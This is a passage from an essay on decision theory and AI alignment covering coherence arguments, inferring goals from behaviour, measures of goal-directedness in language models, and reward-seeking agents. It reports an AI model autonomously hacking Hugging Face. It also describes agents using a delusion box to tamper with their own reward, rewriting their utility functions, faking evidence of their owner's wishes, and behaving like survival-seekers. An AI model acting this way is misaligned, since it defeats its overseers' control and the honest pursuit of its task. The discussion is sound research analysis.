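The step-by-step version also favours the policy after an accident. If someone knocks the robot so that its first twitch goes right, every history it can still reach has a utility of 0 in the first version, so it no longer matters what the robot does. In the step-by-step version, it can still earn 2 points, but only by following its policy from then on.

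Giving the robot 1 point for each action that matches its policy may not make that policy optimal if histories can end early. Suppose the policy begins with the sequence LR, which breaks the robot for good, while any other start lets it run for four steps. Following the policy then earns 2 points, but twitching left twice and following the policy afterwards earns 3. Awarding nothing after the first departure from the policy solves this, because the detour then earns only 1.

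The construction also works when the environment is random. Whatever the environment returns, the agent follows its policy and gets the maximum utility, so the probabilities make no difference. For a robot that chooses each action by tossing a coin, we can give all histories the same utility, which makes every policy equally good.

Shah adds the example of an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Like the twitching robot, it does not seem to be aiming at anything, and no series of trades would exploit it.

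### Why the axioms allow this

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms restrict how an agent ranks lotteries over a set of outcomes, but do not specify what the outcomes are. If the outcomes are whole histories, there are 40,320 ways to rank the robot's eight histories without ties, all compatible with the axioms. LRR ranks first in 5,040 of them. Seeing the robot produce LRR narrows the possibilities to those 5,040, but cannot show that its preferences are inconsistent.

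By the same reasoning, the agent that paid three cents in the money pump to get its own apple back was not necessarily exploited, because it may have wanted a history that included those three trades. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home, which does not mean the airline has exploited a traveller who wanted to visit Paris.

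### Describing the options finely enough

Decision theorists discussed this problem well before AI researchers did. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome illustrated it with a man called Maurice, an example that *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) examines in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

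These preferences run in a circle. The circle disappears if we split "home" into two outcomes, staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Maurice then ranks the first outcome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second outcome.

We can always find a utility function that fits an agent's choices if we describe each option partly by what the agent could have had instead. For example, three options allow three pairwise choices. Those choices then involve six different outcomes, each appearing only once, so the preferences can't form a circle. Giving each chosen outcome a utility of 1 and each rejected one a utility of 0 fits any choices, much as Shah's construction does.

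Maurice's redescription seems fair, since cowardice is a real difference. But Broome worried that if every difference counts, transitivity rules out no preferences. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Transitivity can then rule some out, but only once someone has decided which preferences are rational. Many philosophers had hoped that decision theory could avoid this by accepting any consistent set of preferences. *Rational preferences and reindividuation* defends their hope, arguing that standard decision theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant.

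We cannot tell from behaviour alone which description is right. Maurice can never choose between home-having-refused-Rome and home-having-refused-the-mountains, because he is never offered both. James Dreier pointed out that even repeating a choice does not help, because the second offer comes later and may differ in other ways. Dreier suggested asking people whether they had such differences in mind. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović reviews the main attempts to limit redescription and finds each either too permissive or unjustified. Filipović would rather reject the finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity do not hold in every domain.

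### What follows from the construction

Any agent with a fixed policy acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function over histories. This does not imply that the agent is goal-directed, in the sense of reliably bringing about certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change, because the twitching robot does neither. An argument from the axioms to goal-directed behaviour therefore needs another premise about what the utility function depends on, for instance that the agent cares about the state of the world and not about the exact order of its own movements.

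The axioms still rule out some behaviour once someone fixes what counts as an outcome. For example, if outcomes are just amounts of money, no utility function fits the common choices in the Allais paradox.

The construction also doesn't show that AI systems will lack goals. Shah disputes the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, but not the separate claim that people are likely to build machines with goals. A robot could contain an excellent model of the world and just twitch, without ever using the model. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but the reason lies in what people choose to build rather than in the axioms. If a program explicitly contained a utility function and maximised it, Shah would usually expect goal-directed behaviour, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

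The extra premise also matters to a common argument that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. Maximising this function might result in only a sore toe. The catastrophic cases involve functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and these functions already describe an agent with goals.

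### Kosoy on agents assumed to have goals

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubts that Yudkowsky ever said they did. Kosoy reads him as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. Kosoy argues that such agents deserve study because they are both the main source of risk from AI and the most direct defence against it, since protecting the world from a dangerous AI would take elaborate long-term plans.

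This makes the theorems a modelling tool, so Shah's construction is no objection to them, but it also means they give no reason to expect any particular machine to have goals. Kosoy concedes that learning that a goal-directed agent maximises some expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints on the utility function, and concludes that theorists should look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

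### Grace on pressure towards consistency

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas forecasting requires probabilities. Even if the axioms rule out no behaviour, they may still make some behaviour more likely.

Her mechanism depends on what happens inside the agent. Two couples may sit in parked cars for different reasons. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and will probably drive off once they settle the dispute. Similarly, a twitching creature may have preferences that its twitching does not satisfy. An outsider can always invent a utility function that fits the twitches, but if the creature notices the conflict and can change itself, it will behave differently.

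Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that justified the upgrade. The program may simply like agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, then it and its makers have a reason to change it. A more consistent competitor would also have an advantage over it.

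Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated. It will then waste less and have more effect in one direction, which makes it more goal-directed. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no such reason to change. Its owner might still change it after refusing to give thirteen blue balls for a red one on Monday and finding that the agent gave fifteen on Tuesday.

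This is a plausible account of how consistency could lead to goals, but it assumes an agent that already has preferences about ordinary things such as money and memberships. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) includes that condition, describing some pressure towards goal-directedness "given some minimal initial level" of it. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The arguments also may not apply to a system that has tendencies to act but no underlying preferences.

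### Fernandez on the best way to predict a system

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, asks when it is useful to treat something as a utility maximiser. A chess player could in principle predict a program's next move by working through its source code by hand, but asking which move would help the program win is much quicker. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts just as well as one that models the whole world and picks the highest-utility actions, and it is far shorter. On Fernandez's account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by treating it as a utility maximiser.

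Random twitching fails this test, however complicated it is. A list of 1,000 random twitches takes about 1,000 bits to write down. A utility function that singles out the same list must also contain those bits, and the program needs further instructions for maximising it. Lucius Bushnaq makes a related point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he says that the less coherently a system acts, the longer the utility function needed to describe it. Under this test, expected utility maximisation excludes some systems, but without a sharp boundary.

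Shah replied to Fernandez that many people can best predict a laptop by treating it as wanting something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This objection works against a definition based on what is convenient for a particular observer, but is weaker against the one based on program length. Program length doesn't depend on what anyone knows about laptops, though it does vary between programming languages by up to a constant. Another commenter pointed out a practical drawback. To find out whether a proposed AI fits the definition, one would have to work out how it behaves, and could then just check whether it deceives people.

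### The 2026 exchange

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky commented on Shah's essay that it misses how the original argument works. Most reinforcement learning grades an agent on later outcomes, so training penalises strategies that go round in circles, and natural selection does the same to animals. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but training "would crush out" such preferences. As evidence, he cited an incident that July in which a model OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). He thought a model with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

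One commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason still to be given, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, and the commenter strongly expects future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that expectation is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

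Another participant replied that the term "coherence arguments" has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that Shah's title is therefore false. Much of the dispute is about what the term means, but both sides accept that the conclusion depends on how people train the machines.

A disagreement about markets was less about the meaning of words. The first commenter imagined teenagers in a pretend stock market who care nothing for pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up obvious profits. The reply was that they would soon run out of money, and more consistent traders would then set the prices. This is right if trading requires money and someone in the market wants money, but the second condition is again an assumption about what the agents care about.

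Training can remove only odd preferences that lower the score. If the twitching robot gets a point for ending with a twitch to the right, training will change a policy that ends with a twitch to the left, but it has no effect on the order of the first two twitches. Training also doesn't determine what the agent will do in situations it never encountered.

### Restricting the utility function

The missing premise could be a rule about which utility functions count, such as a rule that utility may depend only on the final state. Suppose each of the robot's three twitches moves it one place left or right from position 0, so that it finishes at −3, −1, 1 or 3. After LR or RL, it is back at 0 with one step left. Under its coin-toss policy, it then moves right after LR and left after RL. One of these moves must be a mistake unless the robot is indifferent between finishing at 1 and at −1. If we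 rule out indifference between final positions, only 28 of the robot's 128 possible policies make the best choice after every sequence for some ranking of those positions.

An observer who sees a single run still can't exclude anything, because any of the eight histories is optimal for a robot whose utility is highest where that history ends. The rule also excludes too much. Suppose two people each promise a dying friend to burn a bundle of letters unread. One keeps the promise. The other reads the letters, burns them and eventually forgets what they said. The final state is the same either way, so no utility function over final states can rank keeping the promise above breaking it. The rule would also exclude the vacuum cleaner's score, which depends on every step. We could add a record of promises and past scores to the state, but once the state records the whole history, the rule excludes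 nothing.

A second candidate is to allow only simple utility functions. This rules out the function that singles out 1,000 random twitches, but it still allows the one for Shah's agent that prefers actions starting with "A", which just counts those actions. A fixed limit on length would also exclude a builder who has promised to follow 300 pages of specifications, even though the builder is plainly pursuing a goal, for example by reordering a door when the wrong one arrives. Fernandez's comparison handles both cases better, because the rule "choose A" is shorter than any program that maximises the number of A's, and a list of what the builder would do in every circumstance is much longer than the specifications.

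One can also require the utility function to predict choices in situations the observer hasn't seen. The function that gives LRR a utility of 1 and everything else 0 fails, because it doesn't predict what the robot would do after starting with R. The hypothesis that the robot wants to finish at position 1 predicts that it will move left after RR and right after RL. The robot does the first but not the second. This requirement comes closest to the ordinary idea of a goal, which includes adapting to new circumstances. It still counts the agent that prefers A's as having a goal, since that agent's choices are perfectly predictable, and it can exclude an agent that has a goal but misunderstands an unfamiliar situation.

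Promises can also make choices look inconsistent. Someone refuses £50 for a concert ticket on Monday and gives the ticket away on Tuesday, having promised it to a friend. If an observer records only tickets and money, no utility function predicts both choices. Recording the promise makes them easy to predict, but the observer has to know in advance that promises are worth recording.

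## Inferring goals from behaviour and measuring goal-directedness

People usually infer what someone wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this as the problem of finding a reward that a given policy would maximise in a given environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. Engineers often prefer learning the reward to copying the behaviour, because a machine that has the reward can outperform the person who demonstrated the task, or do the task in a new environment.

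### One policy, many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Early algorithms avoided this solution by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

Suppose Sam parties when healthy and relaxes when sick. An observer who knows the discount factor of 0.8, the chances of falling ill and three of Sam's four rewards still can't work out the fourth, the reward for partying while healthy. Any value above about 9.19 makes Sam's policy optimal, so Sam's behaviour is as consistent with a reward of 1,000 as with the true value of 10.

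Watching Sam in other circumstances helps. If parties become riskier, Sam gives them up at some point, and the chance q of staying healthy at that point satisfies

reward for partying = 15.31 − 8.75q.

With a reward of 10, Sam stops when q falls below 0.61, and with a reward of 11, when it falls below 0.49. (Above 15.31, Sam parties whatever the risk.)

This calculation assumes that Sam knows the risk. A Sam who values parties at 11, but thinks the chance of staying healthy is 0.49 when it is really 0.61, stops at the same point as a well-informed Sam who values them at 10. The calculation also assumes that Sam chooses perfectly, which people don't. A common remedy is to assume that people make random mistakes, and make serious ones less often. But many human errors are systematic, and an algorithm based on random errors will infer a preference from a repeated mistake.

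### Separating goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could work out a person's reward and errors together. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

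Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a person's planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. If an assistant has only this evidence, then whatever it does to serve the person, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

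Suppose one agent perfectly maximises Sam's reward R, and another perfectly minimises −R, which reverses the sign of every reward. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the agent chooses by its own rule from then on.

| State and action | Value under R | Value under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, party | 35.71 | −35.71 |
| Healthy, relax | 35.10 | −35.10 |
| Sick, party | 22.00 | −22.00 |
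| Sick, relax | 23.81 | −23.81 |

The maximiser picks the higher number in the middle column and the minimiser picks the lower number in the last column. Both party when healthy and relax when sick. They would also act the same way in every other environment, so further observation can't tell them apart. The difference matters once an assistant adopts the reward and maximises it, because an assistant that had settled on −R would give Sam the worst life available by Sam's own standards.

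Giving more weight to simpler explanations, as AIXI does, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds only a few bits, so simplicity hardly favours R over −R.

A preference for simplicity may even favour absurd explanations. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always follows Sam's policy. Another has a reward of 1 point for each action that matches the policy and a planner that looks only one step ahead. A short program can build either explanation from the policy itself. Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain at least as much information as the policy, so none can be much shorter than these.

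A realistic account of a person is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such bias and also decide what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. When psychologists asked people which of the Allais choices were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that a realistic account is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes that length is measured in a reasonable programming language.

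Yet people judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, for instance that someone who burns the dinner probably didn't want it burnt. Their result shows that a machine would also need some assumptions, and they hope that a few, combined with enough data, would suffice.

### The intentional stance

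The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding standard, on which attributing goals to a system is justified to the extent that doing so helps to predict it. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

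Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to describe mechanically, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves that path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo responds directly to the position on the board, but it is easier to describe by its goal of winning, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

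### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the stance into a calculation. An observer starts with equal belief in two hypotheses. Under the device hypothesis, a rule connects what the system has just observed to what it does next. Under the agent hypothesis, the system has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it. If D and G are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

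probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D).

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device's move depends only on the square ahead and its last move, which makes 24 possible situations. The observer learns the device's rule by watching its moves. The first time a situation comes up, the observer gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. An agent's goal is one of the four balloons, and the observer learns in a similar way how reliably the agent takes the best move.

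Turning in the right places is much better evidence of a goal than walking straight ahead. Suppose the triangle makes six moves to a balloon, each the only best move at the time. Counting only that balloon, the agent hypothesis gives these moves a probability of 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28. If the route is a straight line, the same situation recurs, so the device hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/84 and the odds favour an agent by only 3 to 1. If every move comes in a new situation, the device hypothesis gives them a probability of (1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096 and the odds are about 146 to 1.

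The next table gives the surprise (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) of some longer paths under each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the lower surprise predicts the path better, and a difference of d means odds of eᵈ to 1 in its favour.

| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
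| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by more than 900 to 1, and a clumsy route to a distant balloon also counts as an agent's. Random movement has low probability under both hypotheses. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis had a surprise of 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis's 64.5. Allowing for occasional changes of goal reduced the agent hypothesis's surprise to 30.3.

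Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. If the devices include every possible program, some of them plan towards goals, and the agent hypothesis can never gain more than a fixed advantage over the devices. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer, as Dennett's view implies.

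### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better one can predict a policy by assuming a particular utility function than by guessing at random. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The proposed utility function U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

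We first need to know what U predicts. Assuming a perfect maximiser would be too strict, because a single wrong turn would refute it. For every expected utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond that level of success. With a single decision, these policies all have the form

probability of action a = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′)), summed over all actions a′,

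where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. The number β measures how strongly utility governs the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser.

We then choose the β that best predicts the mouse. A probability of 0.8 requires exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability this gives to the mouse's actual move is

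0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because β can be negative. Someone who knows U and knows that the mouse minimises it can predict every move. The score depends on how unlikely the mouse's success or failure at getting cheese is to be an accident, and perfect failure is as unlikely by accident as perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two mice if we already knew which utility function we meant, but it wouldn't help us search for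 one, since minimising U is the same as maximising −U.

When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen set achieves. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer restrict utility to other variables, such as who has the cheese. The score is zero if the agent can't influence those variables, and it can be misleadingly low if the observer overlooks the variable that the agent cares about.

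One test of the measure used a grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff. The score fell as the agent acted at random more often. It also fell when the goal grew from one square to four, because success then required less precise behaviour. But the highest score across all utility functions stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

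The measure can't always separate final goals from intermediate ones either. If the agent's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that should be easier to compute. It compares how likely a policy is to come from solving for a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to come from choosing a policy at random. In environments with ten states, the best indicator of how a policy was produced was whether it ever stayed in the same state, which random policies do more often. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activity of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. It could distinguish copies of the model trained on one word fragment per text from copies trained on all of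 them. This is evidence that training leaves detectable traces, but not that either copy had a goal.

### World models in agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. The theorem uses a policy and a goal to find a model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model of the world to find a goal.

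The agent in the theorem accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

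In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose Sam will now pursue any goal we set, and we want to know how likely Sam is to stay healthy after a party. Goal A succeeds if Sam stays healthy after at most k of the next ten parties attended while healthy, and goal B succeeds if Sam stays healthy after more than k of them. Sam can't change the odds at any one party, so the best policy is to choose the likelier goal. The true chance is 0.7, so goal A has a probability of 0.35 when k = 6 and 0.62 when k = 7. A perfect Sam therefore chooses B when k = 6 and A when k = 7, and we can infer a chance of about 0.7 from where the choice changes.

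A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally likely. But if its success rate is always at least a tenth of the best possible, it can't choose a goal that is less than a tenth as likely as the other. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, goals of up to 2,001 sub-goals and δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.05, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have accurate information about common events. It may know much less about rare events. For P = 0.001, the same agent could be wrong by 0.003, three times the true value, so it could be unaware of a rare accident.

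An agent that is good only at reaching a desired next state does not need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to produce that state, but not how likely the action is to succeed.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise. For a randomising agent, the proof requires a success rate of more than half the best possible rate.

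"Contain" here means that someone could calculate the probabilities from the agent's policy. The theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally, a point Levine makes about a related theorem by Richens and Everitt. It also doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, since the experimenter supplies them. If we know neither the goal nor the model, we can't infer both from behaviour alone, just as we couldn't infer both the value of parties and Sam's belief about the risk from Sam's switching point.

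### Measurements of language models

One way to track AI agents is to measure how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they complete. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take such a person about sixteen hours. This measures performance, which depends on both an agent's ability and how consistently the agent uses it.

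Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score expected from full use of the model's abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough that it should reach 18 cm, but it builds a 17 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement over random choice that its skill should allow. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

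To estimate a model's abilities, they tested it on the parts of each task separately. They recorded its errors when its only job was to find the height of a block, for example, and then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and three, four or five blocks. The four tasks were:

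- building the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- building those two towers while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appeared
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Several models made full use of their abilities when dividing blocks of known height, but most fell short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again, but instead built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness measure captures a stable property of the models. Telling a model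 to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Long conversations don't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when led through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than when given the whole task. But training may also have taught these models to be brief. The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model that trades accuracy for brevity could score poorly even if it is pursuing both goals well. All eight models are now old, and the study left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies.

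*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of an agent aiming for the goal square.

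Keys did affect the model's behaviour, even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer using the intentional stance would predict the model's behaviour better by assuming a weak attraction to keys as well as the goal it was given.

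They also looked inside the model for evidence of whether its errors came from mistaken beliefs or a lack of effort. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it started to reason. The reconstruction identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, so many errors may have come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid.

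Some of those moves probably fit by luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction did. When the researchers altered the internal activity that the reconstruction relied on, one layer at a time, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at particular points in the text. The reconstruction may therefore contain information that the model has but does not use to choose a move.

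## Whether reward-trained agents pursue reward

The useless keys that GPT-OSS-20B collected suggest that training can give a model aims that are not in its instructions. Reward is an obvious candidate for such an aim, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns it. Some programs estimate the reward that each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. In most current systems, however, the training process uses reward to adjust a neural network, and the finished network may not estimate reward when it acts.

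### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI that calculate expected reward. It gives them a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace whatever the environment sends, including the reward, with anything it chooses.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has ten steps left and starts on square A with both squares dirty. At each step a sensor counts the clean squares and sends the count to the cleaner as its reward. If the cleaner spends its first step programming the box, the reading is 2 from then on.

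| Plan | Total reward received | Total of squares that are really clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares | 18 | 18 |
| Use the delusion box | 20 | 0 |

A cleaner that maximises the reward it receives uses the box, while one that maximises the number of clean squares cleans the floor. The name of the box is a little misleading, because the reward maximiser has no false beliefs. It knows the floor is dirty, but it valued a clean floor only as a way to get a high reading.

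Giving an agent a utility function does not by itself stop it from manipulating its own observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations, such as seeing a clean floor, and the quickest way to see one is often to use the delusion box, which lets the agent write its own observations. Their prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, to make its observations perfectly predictable. Their knowledge-seeking agent does not, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

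Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. Once the reward maximiser has set the box to give the highest reward, its total reward can fall only if something changes or destroys its program. They conclude that, under reasonable conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

### Utility over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history, then applies the utility function to that model instead of to its observations.

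Suppose the cleaner thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the floor is clean. If a sensor that is right nine times out of ten shows "clean", that probability rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the delusion box shows "clean", the probability stays at 0.1, because the box would show "clean" whether or not the floor was clean. The cleaner therefore gains nothing by using the box, and loses a source of information.

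Such an agent calculates utility from its own beliefs, but this gives it no reason to mislead itself, because it judges a plan by what it now expects the plan to do to the floor, not by what it will believe afterwards. A utility function over histories can also avoid giving the agent a reason to mislead itself, because the history includes the action that programmed the box.

The drawback is that the designer has to define a clean floor before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a description that the agent matches to some structure in the model. This builds in assumptions about the environment, so Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in every possible world. He expects it to work for machines that people design to act in the physical world. The agent could still match the description to the wrong thing, or fail to detect that something has altered its sensor.

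Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, would let the agent learn the utility function too. A reward maximiser pursues reward whether or not people want what produces it. Dewey's value learner has a pool of possible utility functions, and scores a plan by

Σ P(h) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the first sum covers the histories h that the plan might produce and the second covers the utility functions U in the pool. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given what happened in that history.

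Suppose the cleaner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its owner wants clean squares and a 20 per cent chance that the owner wants silence. Cleaning is worth 18 points if the owner wants clean squares and nothing if the owner wants silence. Standing idle is worth nothing in the first case and 20 points in the second. The expected score is therefore 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 for cleaning and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for standing idle. Like Russell and Norvig's machine that is unsure what people want, the cleaner does best by asking first, which has an expected score of 14.4 + 4 = 18.4 if asking loses no points.

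The designer must also specify what counts as evidence. If the cleaner treats a press of a "silence" button as proof, however it came about, then it can score 20 by pressing the button itself and standing idle, which is more than it would score by asking. The rule for P(U | h) has to discount evidence that the agent has produced, and in a complicated world such a rule may be as hard to write down as the goal.

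### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An agent can raise its score more directly by changing the scoring rule. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that whether an agent is willing to do this depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose the cleaner can replace its utility function with one that gives 2 points per step whatever happens, and that switching takes no steps. After switching, it has no reason to clean, and we assume it stands idle.

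| How the cleaner evaluates the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
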